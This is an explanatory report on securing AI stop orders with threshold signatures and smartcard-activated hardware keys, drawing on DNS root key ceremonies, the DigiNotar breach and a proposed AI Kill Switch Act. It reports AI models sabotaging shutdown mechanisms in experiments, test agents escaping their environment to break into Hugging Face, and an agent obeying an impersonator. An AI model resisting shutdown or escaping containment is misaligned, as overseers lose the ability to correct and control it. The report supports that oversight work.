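# Threshold Signatures and Smartcard-Activated Hardware Keys for Authorising an AI Stop

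## Stop keys, quorums and two ways to share control

A stop key is a private cryptographic key used to sign stop orders, which are emergency messages telling machines to halt an AI system or restrict what it can do. The machines carry out an order only if it has a digital signature made with the stop key, so whoever controls the key decides whether a stop order takes effect. Leaving the key with one person is risky because that person might misuse it or be unreachable when it is needed.

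Cryptographers have two well-developed ways to require several people to agree before a key signs anything. One is to keep the whole key inside a tamper-resistant device that several people must unlock together with smartcards, as at the ceremonies for the root key of the internet's domain name system. The other is threshold signing, in which keyholders in different places each hold a piece of the key and jointly compute a signature without ever assembling the key. Both methods were developed outside AI, for keys with rather different uses.

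### Why a stop order needs a signature

Suppose a company runs a model in twenty data centres and decides at three in the morning to halt it. Someone sends a stop message to all twenty, but the computers there have no way to verify who sent it. If they act on any correctly formatted message, an extortionist who learns the format can shut the service down. If the night staff insist on hearing from a manager they know, the order arrives late, and a cloned voice might still fool them.

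*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a real case of this kind on a small scale. A stranger changed a display name to match the owner's and gave instructions to an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools with little supervision). The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

Perez, a law professor, argues that stop commands need authentication because control over AI agents is divided. There are at least six places to halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms control them, and a halt at one may leave activity running at another, so several parties need the power to stop an agent. An impostor could pose as any of them, so a stop command needs proof of who sent it and a check that the sender has authority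 to demand that particular intervention. Without these, Perez writes, a system "can be commandeered as easily as halted".

Perez also wants both checks to run outside the AI system, so that the system can neither decide whether a valid order binds it nor disable the enforcement. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, mostly of the 2025 generation, and found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. Newer models may behave differently, but an external check works either way.

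Requiring authentication can, though, prevent a bystander from stopping a machine in an emergency. Anyone can press the red stop button beside an escalator, and this saves lives. For equipment such as a connected oven, Perez proposes a manual control that works without credentials, because a child may be the only person in the kitchen when a fire starts. Signatures suit remote orders with wide effects, where nobody can see the sender and a mistaken halt is expensive.

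A digital signature uses two numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. A signing algorithm produces the signature from the order and the private key. A checking algorithm takes the order, the signature and the public key and returns yes or no. If an attacker changes even one character of the order, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to compute a private key from its public key on today's computers, although quantum computers may change that for the schemes now in common use. The verifier is the software or chip that runs the check before acting. It holds only the public key, so someone who takes it apart finds nothing that helps to forge an order.

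Verifiers can be very small. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed one to be built into AI chips, with the public key hardwired into the circuit and the private key held by an outside authoriser. Each verifier needs roughly 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 copies spread across an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would take up about 0.5% of its area. Hardwiring the public key is worth the loss of flexibility because an attacker who could replace it with their own would not need to steal the private key. The verifier would accept the attacker's orders and reject the real ones.

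A valid signature does not prove that an order is current. Someone who recorded last year's genuine stop order could send it again, and it would still pass the check. Petrie's chips guard against such replays by generating a new random number each time and accepting only a signature that covers it. This requires two-way communication between chip and signer. A stop order broadcast to thousands of machines would more likely carry a serial number and an expiry date, which the verifier would check along with the signature.

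### False stops and blocked stops

Any arrangement for holding a stop key can fail in two ways. A false stop is a validly signed order that should never have gone out, and a blocked stop is a real order that nobody manages to sign. If only one person holds the key, bribing them is enough to cause a false stop, and if they have a heart attack, a real stop may be blocked. Giving a colleague a copy of the key makes a blocked stop less likely but a false stop more likely, because an attacker could bribe either of them.

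The usual remedy is an M-of-N quorum, in which any M of the N keyholders can order a stop but fewer cannot. M keyholders can then issue a false stop if they collude or an attacker takes over their devices. A real stop is blocked if N−M+1 keyholders are absent or hostile, because fewer than M are left to sign. Under a 3-of-7 rule, a stop can still be ordered with four keyholders absent, but not with five.

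| Rule | Keyholders needed for a false stop | Keyholders needed to block a real stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-of-7 | 1 | 7 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7-of-7 | 7 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to N+1. With seven keyholders, raising the number needed to force a false stop by one lowers the number needed to block a real stop by one, and only adding keyholders can raise both. The same trade-off also arises outside cryptography. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in the machinery.

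These counts are best cases, calculated as if keyholders were independent. If seven employees of one company use laptops managed by the same administrator, an attacker who gets the administrator's password may be able to compromise all seven. Their employer can also pressure all of them at once.

In Petrie's design, keyholders sign licences to run instead of stop orders, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip runs only while it holds a recently signed licence and halts when the licence expires. This swaps the columns of the table. Under 3-of-7 licensing, three colluding keyholders can keep a dangerous system running, and five absent ones halt every chip, so a designer who moves from stop orders to licences would have to choose M again. Petrie warns that a thief with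 the authorising keys could issue unlimited licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. The paper recommends a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft and backups in several locations to guard against destruction.

### Splitting a secret into shares

A rule that three people must agree achieves little if one of them has the whole key on a memory stick. Cutting the key into three pieces is a poor fix, because losing any piece loses the key and each piece reveals a third of the digits. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, based on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

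Take a 2-of-3 quorum and let the secret be 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is f(0), the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. The dealer gives each keyholder one other point on the line:

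- keyholder 1 receives f(1) = 8
- keyholder 2 receives f(2) = 11 = 0
- keyholder 3 receives f(3) = 14 = 3

These values are the shares. Keyholders 1 and 2 can extend the line back to zero. A straight line changes by the same amount at every step, so f(0) = 2·f(1) − f(2). This gives 2·8 − 0 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Keyholders 2 and 3 use different multipliers, f(0) = 3·f(2) − 2·f(3). They get 3·0 − 2·3 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11.

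Keyholder 1 cannot work out the secret alone. A share of 8 fits a secret of 5 with slope 3, but it also fits a secret of 6 with slope 2, or a secret of 0 with slope 8. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. Real systems replace 11 with a prime nearly eighty digits long, and for larger quorums they replace the line with a curve. A 3-of-7 scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, an M-of-N scheme needs a polynomial of degree M−1, with every coefficient except the secret chosen at random.

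Shamir's scheme has two weaknesses when the secret is a signing key. The dealer sees the whole key at the start. If the keyholders later pool their shares to sign, the computer they use also holds the whole key, and anyone who has tampered with that computer can copy it. The arrangements below differ mainly in how they deal with this second weakness.

### Three ways to require a quorum

A hardware-held key is a whole private key stored inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs internally and releases only the signature. Each of the N keyholders carries a smartcard, and the device signs once M of them have presented their cards, typically at a ceremony, which is a scripted meeting in front of witnesses. The verifier needs one public key and an ordinary signature check. Because the complete key sits in one device, or in a few identical ones, an attacker who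 recovered it, an attack called key extraction, could sign without the quorum.

Threshold signatures let keyholders sign without assembling the complete key. Each keyholder has a share, on a device that may be in another city or country, and M of them each compute part of the signature. The parts combine into one signature that an ordinary verifier accepts under one ordinary public key. The keyholders can also create the key without a dealer, through distributed key generation (DKG), a protocol that gives each of them a share of a key that no one has ever held whole. An attacker must then compromise M devices to sign. However, the keyholders depend on a more complex protocol, software that implements it correctly, and a channel between their devices that still works in an emergency.

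With separate signatures, also called multisignature or multisig, each keyholder has a complete personal key pair and signs the order independently. The verifier stores all N public keys, checks each signature and acts if at least M different keyholders have signed. This needs no special cryptography, and the signatures show whose keys approved the order. However, when a keyholder leaves, someone must update every verifier. Petrie gives multisignature as an example of a quorum for the authorising keys, but a chip with seven personal keys hardwired into it could never accept replacements for them. With a hardware-held key or a threshold signature, the organisation can replace a keyholder and keep the same public key.

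### The AI Kill Switch Act and the missing keyholders

Two episodes in the summer of 2026 made stopping an AI system a practical concern for legislators. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez points out that neither halt relied on a law made for stopping AI. The Commerce Department used export controls, and Hugging Face relied on its own security team.

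On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules obliging such companies to maintain the technical ability to

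- stop inference, the running of a trained model to produce output
- terminate users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The bill would require companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include loss of control, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. After determining that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime, and penalties for defying the order could reach $20 million a day. The definition excludes structured testing, so the bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face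 break-in, which began in an internal evaluation.

The bill is not law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ended.

The bill does not cover keys, signatures or authentication, or who inside a company may operate the switch. A shutdown order goes to a company, which carries it out, confirms this to the Secretary and then undergoes an audit. A stop key would secure the step between the company's decision and its machines, which the bill leaves to the companies and to later rules. Interference with "a lawful instruction to shut down" would count as a covered incident, but the bill provides no way for a machine, or a night-shift engineer, to recognise a lawful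 instruction. On the government's side, the decision is close to 1-of-1, since the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but needs the consent of neither. Rules on keys seem to belong in the voluntary shutdown standards that the department would have to publish within 180 days.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) also treats the question of who would trigger a stop as dangerously unsettled. The gap is not limited to the United States. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found binding stop requirements in seven, three of which address a system already in operation. None of the frontier developers' own safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. The survey covers duties and powers but not key management, so it leaves open whether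 any laboratory or government has published a stop key under quorum control. Petrie's quorum is a proposal, and its keys would sign licences.

The machines that would receive a stop order also vary in readiness. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls built into chips its lowest readiness grade, which is for technology without even functional prototypes. It gives its highest grade to data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips. Stop orders that a data centre's own systems verify therefore seem much closer to ready than ones that every chip checks for itself.

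Most of the evidence on how quorum-held keys perform over years of use comes from internet infrastructure and from firms that hold digital assets for clients. It applies imperfectly to a stop key, because custody firms sign transactions routinely and the root key's ceremonies are scheduled, whereas a stop key might go unused for years and then have to work within an hour.

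## Signing with one hardware-held key, step by step

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Its root zone, the directory at the top, lists the servers for .org, .com and every other ending. The root key signs a short list of public keys for that zone. The company Verisign holds the private half of one of the listed keys and signs the rest of the zone with it. Resolvers, the programs that look up names for users, correspond to the verifiers of a stop order. They can check these signatures because they already have a copy of the root public key.

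The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is a branch of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names. IANA keeps the private key at two guarded sites, one in Culpeper, Virginia, and one on the US west coast. Its staff usually hold four ceremonies a year. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives the steps. IANA wrote the 2022 version of the procedure for the Keyper, an HSM it is now replacing with the Thales Luna.

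### Who is in the room

IANA calls its keyholders Crypto Officers. Each site has seven, and nobody may serve at both. They come from the internet's technical community, have no affiliation with IANA, ICANN or Verisign, and have no contractual duty to attend. Any three can supply the credentials, such as smartcards, that unlock the site's HSMs. But they cannot reach the credentials or the HSMs without several other people.

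| Role | What the person controls | What the person cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | The running of the ceremony, and the guard key, one of two keys that every deposit box needs | Enter the ceremony room or safe room, or open a safe or a deposit box |
| Internal Witness | Confirmation that everyone followed the script | Enter the ceremony room or safe room |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | The combination of the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs | Enter the site, or open the credentials safe |
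| Safe Security Controller 2 | The combination of the credentials safe, which contains the deposit boxes | Enter the site, or open a deposit box |
| Crypto Officer | The second key to one deposit box | Enter the site, open the box, or unlock an HSM |
| System Administrator | Repairs, and the codes that program the door system | Enter the ceremony room or safe room |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | Enter the site, or restore a backup |

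A signing ceremony takes at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, a controller for each of the two safes, three Crypto Officers and a system administrator. Outside witnesses may watch under escort. Filling every role at both sites takes at least 35 people.

Three officers are enough to satisfy the 3-of-7 rule, but they could not sign anything alone because they could not get into the ceremony room. The normal route also requires an administrator, a witness and both safe controllers, so misusing the key that way takes seven colluders instead of three. These requirements also make a genuine signature easier to block. Only two people at each site know the combination of each safe. If both are away, that site cannot sign even with all seven officers present, unless someone forces the safe open. A company that kept its stop key this way would have to count the safe controllers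 as well as the keyholders when working out how many absences it could tolerate.

### Creating the key and copying it to a second site

IANA creates a new root key at one site and installs it at the other some weeks or months later. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Three officers unlock the first HSM, which generates the key pair internally.
2. Staff read out the fingerprint of the new key, a short code computed from it, so that the witnesses can note it down. They also export the public key.
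3. The HSM exports encrypted copies of the private key, two for each site.
4. Staff restore the key from a copy onto the other HSMs in the building and lock two copies in the equipment safe.
5. Couriers take the remaining copies to the second site in sealed bags.
6. At a later ceremony there, three of that site's officers unlock each HSM, and staff load the key.

The couriers must be IANA staff in trusted roles. They all initial the package, and they should not travel as a group. If they lose track of a copy on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. The key may not enter service until every copy is in its safe. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff generated the current root key in Culpeper on 26 April 2024 and installed it on the west coast on 17 July.

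All this suits a stop key, since a company can create one long before it needs it. The rule about waiting for the second copy matters even more here. If engineers loaded the public key into their verifiers while the private key existed at only one site, a fire there could leave nobody able to sign orders for any data centre. Reading out the fingerprint also helps against the attack that worried Petrie, in which someone swaps the public key for their own. Engineers at each data centre could compare the key in their verifiers with the fingerprint that the witnesses wrote down.

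### From the safe to a signature

Before a ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a signing request, a file with the public keys that it plans to use. IANA staff compute the file's fingerprint and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call. On the day, the participants work through a script:

1. The administrator and a witness escort the others into the safe room, a cage that opens only onto the ceremony room. One controller opens the equipment safe and the other opens the credentials safe.
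2. Staff take out an HSM and a laptop. Each officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator and removes a sealed bag containing a credential.
3. Staff start the laptop from a disc that nobody can write to and connect it to the HSM, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes.
4. Three credentials go into the HSM one at a time, each with a PIN if the device requires one. The key is now usable.
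5. Staff load the request. Either a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out its fingerprint, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the software traces the request back to the previous one.
6. The HSM signs, and staff copy the result onto a portable drive for Verisign.
7. Staff deactivate the HSM. Three officers must stay in the room until they have done so.
8. Staff seal the equipment and credentials in signed, tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes before anyone leaves.

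The ceremony on 30 April 2026 was scheduled for four and a half hours, including work on retiring two old HSMs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) has the schedule, films and logs.

One ceremony covers a quarter. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a list of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. Verisign can publish them in turn without using the root key again. Everyone knows months ahead when the next signature is due and roughly what it will cover.

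A stop order has neither property, which makes step 5 the hardest to copy. IANA's staff receive a file in a familiar format from a known sender, with time to check it, and software can compare it with the last one. Stop keyholders would receive a new text during an incident, and they would have to decide whether the text was authentic and the order justified. The HSM signs whatever the laptop sends, so a tampered laptop could display an order to halt one model while sending an order to halt every model, and three honest keyholders would have authorised the wrong order. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing on a few short templates in advance, so that only the system's name, the serial number and the expiry time changed. Keyholders could then compute the order's fingerprint on a second computer and compare it with the laptop's.

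Timing is the other problem, since IANA's policy requires only that staff be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. Steps 7 and 8 also seem less suited to an emergency, because the first stop order might be too narrow and a second might have to follow within the hour. Resealing everything in between would waste time, but leaving the HSM unlocked after some keyholders had left would let fewer than three people sign. IANA's rule that the quorum stays while the device is active would prevent this, but three keyholders might then have to stay for days.

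IANA's limit on what the root key may sign is also worth adopting unchanged. The key may sign only the list of keys for the root zone, or itself as proof that the private key exists. If a company also used its stop key for something like software updates, it would have to unlock the key often, and each unlocking would give someone another chance to slip in a false order.

### A PIN that anyone can look up

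The same policy sets the PIN of every smartcard to 11223344. This PIN predates IANA's latest hardware. The *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2012) from Packet Clearing House, another operator of DNS infrastructure, tells the administrator to insert cards 1, 2 and 4 and enter the same number.

Nobody can forget a public PIN between ceremonies, but it cannot protect a stolen card as a PIN normally does. IANA can accept this weakness because the officers never take their credentials home. They carry only a metal deposit-box key, which is useless without the guard key, the safe combination and a way into the building. Security depends on those locks, on the sealed bags that would reveal tampering, and on the number of people watching.

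This also limits what the officers can prevent. If too few can attend and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff ask officers to send their box keys by courier. If that fails, staff may drill the boxes open on camera. The officers' consent is therefore not mathematically required. Staff who could open both safes could get the credentials without the officers, but the damage and broken seals would show, which should deter them.

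For a stop key, a company would have to decide whom the quorum is meant to restrain. Locks and witnesses on its own premises restrain outsiders and individual employees well, but restrain the company much less. Keyholders who kept their cards with them would have a firmer veto and could set out for the HSM at once. Each card would then need a secret PIN, because otherwise a thief with three cards could form a quorum.

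### One whole key and two quorums

The root key is not split, even though two groups of seven people are involved. The process uses three different secrets, and the quorums apply to two of them.

| Secret | Where it is | Whose cooperation it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key | Whole inside every HSM, and whole but encrypted in every backup | Nobody holds a share of it |
| The credentials that unlock an HSM | In deposit boxes at each site | 3 of the site's 7 Crypto Officers |
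| The key that encrypts the backups | Inside the HSMs, and in seven shares kept elsewhere | 5 of 7 Recovery Key Share Holders |

The Recovery Key Share Holders take no part in ordinary signing. In the 2022 procedure, each keeps a smartcard with one share of the backup key in a bank deposit box or similar place, and proves once a year that the card is still there. IANA would call on them if, for example, both HSMs at a site lost their contents. Five holders would bring their shares, new HSMs would reassemble the backup key from them, and staff could then decrypt a backup of the signing key. Five dishonest holders could do the same on their own equipment if they obtained a backup, so the backups stay in the equipment safes.

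Shamir's secret sharing protects the backup key and, depending on the manufacturer, may also protect the unlocking credentials. Some HSMs count valid cards, and others reassemble an unlocking secret from shares stored on the cards. In either case, once three credentials have been entered, the chip computes the signature with the complete private key, as it would if one person had activated it.

ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* explains that the Keyper and the Luna arrange the other two secrets differently. The Keyper has one key for authorising the cards and another for encrypting backups, which are stored on smartcards. The Luna uses a single "domain key" for both purposes, and its backups can be stored only on a dedicated backup HSM. Making or restoring a backup also takes more kinds of credential than before, so the Recovery Key Share Holders now receive full sets of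 credentials, including the kind that operates the signing key. The quorums are still five of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders and three Crypto Officers.

Because the two sites share a single domain key, the credentials in Culpeper are identical to those on the west coast, and three credentials from one site would unlock an HSM at the other. ICANN accepts this because each officer's metal key still fits a box at only one site. The separation between the two groups of officers now depends on those deposit boxes, whereas the Keyper enforced it electronically. A company planning two sites with separate groups of stop keyholders should find out which secrets its HSMs share before it buys them. If its keyholders carried their credentials instead of leaving them in boxes, one keyholder from the first site and two from the second might be enough to unlock either device.

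### Replacing a keyholder

When a Crypto Officer resigns, the old and new officers meet at the site. The old officer opens the deposit box with the administrator, and both officers check what is inside. Staff replace the lock, or move the new officer to a vacant box, and hand over two new metal keys, which the new officer tests. The credential can stay in service. IANA replaced two west-coast officers this way in February 2025 and one in Culpeper that November. If an officer disappears with the metal key, staff force the box open, check its contents and enrol someone else. When a safe controller leaves, the safe needs a new combination because that person knows the old one.

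Recovery Key Share Holders take their key shares home, so replacing them requires more trust. The outgoing holder hands over the share in its sealed bag in front of the administrator and a witness, at any convenient place. They check the bag's serial number and look for signs of tampering. An intact seal is the only evidence that the outgoing holder did not copy the share.

A backup can still be restored after one or two of the seven shares are lost. Losing a third makes that impossible, but ordinary signing continues because the HSMs hold the backup key themselves. Replacing a lost share is laborious. Under the 2022 procedure, all seven holders have to attend while an HSM creates a new backup key and splits it, and staff then have to load that key into every HSM at both sites.

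If a company kept its stop keyholders' credentials on site, it could replace any keyholder in an afternoon without changing anything in a data centre. If keyholders carried their cards with them, the company would have to get the card back from anyone who left. A card it could not recover would still count towards the quorum until staff issued a new set.

### Changing the key itself

Changing the root key is far slower, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key first. IANA has done it twice. According to a history of the changes on NOG.fi, the first moved from 2017 to 2018 because the measurements of resolvers' readiness were too noisy. Preparations for a second, planned for 2021, stopped when the pandemic kept the keyholders from travelling.

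In April 2023 IANA generated a replacement key on its Keypers. The same month, it learned that the manufacturer would stop making them and had no successor planned. The Keyper cannot transfer a private key to another maker's device, which protects against theft but also meant that IANA could not buy new HSMs and keep using the old key. IANA abandoned the 2023 key without using it and started again on the Luna. The dates of the change come from the ceremony list and IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* (DNSSEC is the signature system of the DNS).

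| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | Staff generate the new key in Culpeper |
| 17 July 2024 | Staff install it on the west coast |
| 11 January 2025 | The new public key appears in the root zone, in a list that the old key signs |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update themselves begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
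| 22 March 2027 | Planned removal of the old key from the root zone |
| From April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old key from the HSMs |

Self-updating resolvers accept a new key after they have seen it for 30 days in a list signed by the old key. IANA can reverse the change until the old key is revoked. At the April 2026 ceremony, its staff signed fallback lists for the coming quarter as well as the normal ones.

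On 15 October ICANN announced that that month's key change had finished as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. The German newsletter Domain Brief queried the root zone on the morning after the change and found the new signature in place, and Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers validated the answers. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* also mentions two isolated complaints. An administrator reported that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so email piled up, and the owner of an Asus router found that its firmware contained only the old key.

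As in those two complaints, a stop key's verifiers would reject genuine orders if someone forgot to update them. The DNS failures came to light within a day or two because resolvers check signatures constantly and people notice when their email stops. A verifier might not receive its first stop order for years, and the fault could go unnoticed until then. After any key change, a company would therefore need to send every data centre a signed test order that produces a confirmation without halting anything. Petrie's hardwired chips could not take a new key.

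The gradual method also assumes that the old key is safe. A thief who had copied it could use it to introduce their own key, and IANA covers this case in a separate document, the *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). IANA also expects to publish each future key about two years before it takes over, partly so that the key can come into use early if necessary. A company could go further and load two public keys into its verifiers from the first day, keeping the private half of the second in another maker's HSM at another site. It could then switch keys without waiting for an update to reach every data centre, and it would not have to start again if one maker discontinued its HSM. However, it would have to guard a second whole key.

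## How a hardware-held key is lost, blocked or misused

IANA ran its root key ceremonies for ten years before it first postponed one, in February 2020, because a safe would not open. No attacker was involved. A similar failure with a stop key would block the stop. Intruders and faulty devices can also produce signatures that no keyholder approved, which would trigger a false stop if the key were a stop key.

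### A safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony on the west coast, IANA's staff began replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing the old model. One safe opened as usual. The other safe contained HSMs, and its lock signalled that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move.

In *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Davies (2020), the head of IANA, describes a small group trying to diagnose a safe that would not open, without being able to see the fault. The safe controller might have misdialled, which had happened before, and the lock imposes growing delays after wrong attempts. If the lock was broken, a clumsy repair could make things worse, since both the lock and the safe resist tampering. The group called in a locksmith to drill, as the manufacturer prescribes. The job was planned for a few hours but took about 20 hours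 over two days, partly because the drilling triggered the lock's defences.

Three Crypto Officers were able to stay, and IANA held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February, three days late. One of them recalled in *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a post for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, that the ceremony ended just in time for a postponed flight to Melbourne.

The delay did no harm. The signatures were for April to June, so IANA still had six weeks to produce them, and it could have moved the ceremony to Culpeper. A stop order has no such margin. The staff also found the fault only because they opened the safe a day early for maintenance. A stop key's safe might stay shut for years, and the keyholders would discover a jammed bolt during the emergency. A company should therefore open each safe on a schedule and never service both sites at once.

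### When the maker stops making the device

A discontinued lock costs a few days, but a discontinued HSM can cost the key. When IANA chose the Keyper, it was the only viable HSM with an overall rating of level 4, the highest in the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard, and IANA tailored its procedures to it. After the maker announced the end of production, ICANN drew up criteria for a successor. Among other things, it wanted

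- level 4 certification, or level 3 if other safeguards could make up the difference
- the ability to keep the key through long storage without external power
- M-of-N control over configuration, operation and backups
- usage logs for auditors
- a display, and a keypad or card reader
- a case that would fit in the existing safes
- a maker with a solid reputation and long-term prospects.

The Thales Luna and a device from Utimaco passed this first screening and went on to tests under ceremony conditions. ICANN judged both suitable, and preferred the Luna for its built-in display and dedicated backup device. The Luna's level 3 certification was still under review in February 2024, but IANA decided to create the new key on it, assuming the device would be certified before the key entered service.

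To switch to the new HSMs, IANA had to revise its practice statement, which required level 4, and adapt its signing software to work with both kinds of HSM during the overlap. The plan for setting up the first Luna required all seven Culpeper officers and all seven Recovery Key Share Holders to attend in person, whereas ordinary signing takes three officers. The old root key could not leave the Keypers, so ICANN also had to replace it, and scheduled that change for October 2026, three and a half years after the news.

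IANA had enough spare Keypers to continue for many years, but it did not want to rely on devices their maker would no longer support, so it worked to replace them on what ICANN called an aggressive timeline. A company with a stop key should still keep spares, in case a device fails before its replacement is ready. It could also look for an HSM that can transfer its key to another maker's device, but then anyone who got past the quorum could take the key out of the HSM.

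### DigiNotar and the keys that stayed active

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates so browsers can check that a public key belongs to a particular website. It kept the HSM holding its main signing keys in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a double set of doors. In 2011 an intruder obtained hundreds of false certificates without needing to enter the room.

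*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the breach. The intruder broke into two public web servers with outdated software on 17 June, and by 1 July had tunnelled into the part of the network that contained the signing servers and the HSM. The intruder created the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had administrator rights on the servers that stored the logs and had tampered with the records.

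DigiNotar's office procedures required a second employee to check each certificate request, but the HSM did not enforce this. Once an authorised employee had activated a signing key with a smartcard and a PIN, the server's software could get certificates signed automatically. Anyone who controlled the server could then bypass the office procedures and send requests directly to the HSM.

The Fox-IT investigation did not establish exactly how DigiNotar employees activated the keys, and the investigators listed this as an open question. A common account of the breach, that employees had left their activation cards in the HSMs, is therefore not established by the investigation. DigiNotar could produce no record of when anyone had used the cards, and the HSM erased its own logs whenever someone switched it off. DigiNotar had not copied those logs to a separate server, as the manufacturer recommended.

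The investigators did find that several keys had been active all the time. A certificate authority regularly signs lists of the certificates it has cancelled, and DigiNotar's servers did this automatically, which requires an active key. The intruder also took over the server for certificates used in retail card payments, but the smartcard for that authority had reportedly been in a vault throughout. That authority was the only one of DigiNotar's that the investigators could clear of issuing false certificates.

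DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, when staff repaired a broken routine test and it found certificates that were not in the office records. Staff cancelled the ones they found and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem. They had missed a certificate for Google's sites, which an attacker then used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. This certificate was discovered on 28 August, after Google's Chrome browser, which runs an extra check on Google's own certificates, warned a user in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

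Deactivating the keys after each use, as IANA does, and keeping the HSM off the network would have helped. Requiring three smartcards instead of one would not have, because the intruder arrived after activation. A company with a stop key has no cancellation lists to sign, but it has a stronger temptation to leave the HSM unlocked, because it wants to be able to send an order quickly. Automatic test orders would also keep the HSM unlocked, since it can sign them unattended only if the key is always active. The keyholders should unlock the HSM for each test, and someone should record every use of a card on paper or on a separate system.

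### Flaws in HSMs and smartcards

The intruder at DigiNotar used the HSM's normal signing function. A flaw in the device itself can be worse, because it may let an attacker copy the key and sign elsewhere for as long as verifiers accept the key.

*Everybody Be Cool This Is A Robbery* (Campana, 2019), presented at the Black Hat security conference, describes a remote attack that takes over an HSM. The security team at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, found the attack while auditing products the company uses. It worked through the commands that the HSM accepts from the computer it serves, so the attacker did not have to open the case or present anyone's credentials. The attacker could extract the keys and install altered firmware, the device's internal software.

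According to CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, the manufacturer, Gemalto, confirmed that the device was its SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2 and patched the flaws. The altered firmware can survive an update, so the patch may not fix a device that was already compromised. CERT-EU thought it plausible that HSMs in critical infrastructure already contained similar backdoors. The device also had a level 3 certificate, which CERT-EU took as evidence that certification alone does not guarantee security. IANA accepted the same level for the Luna, a different product.

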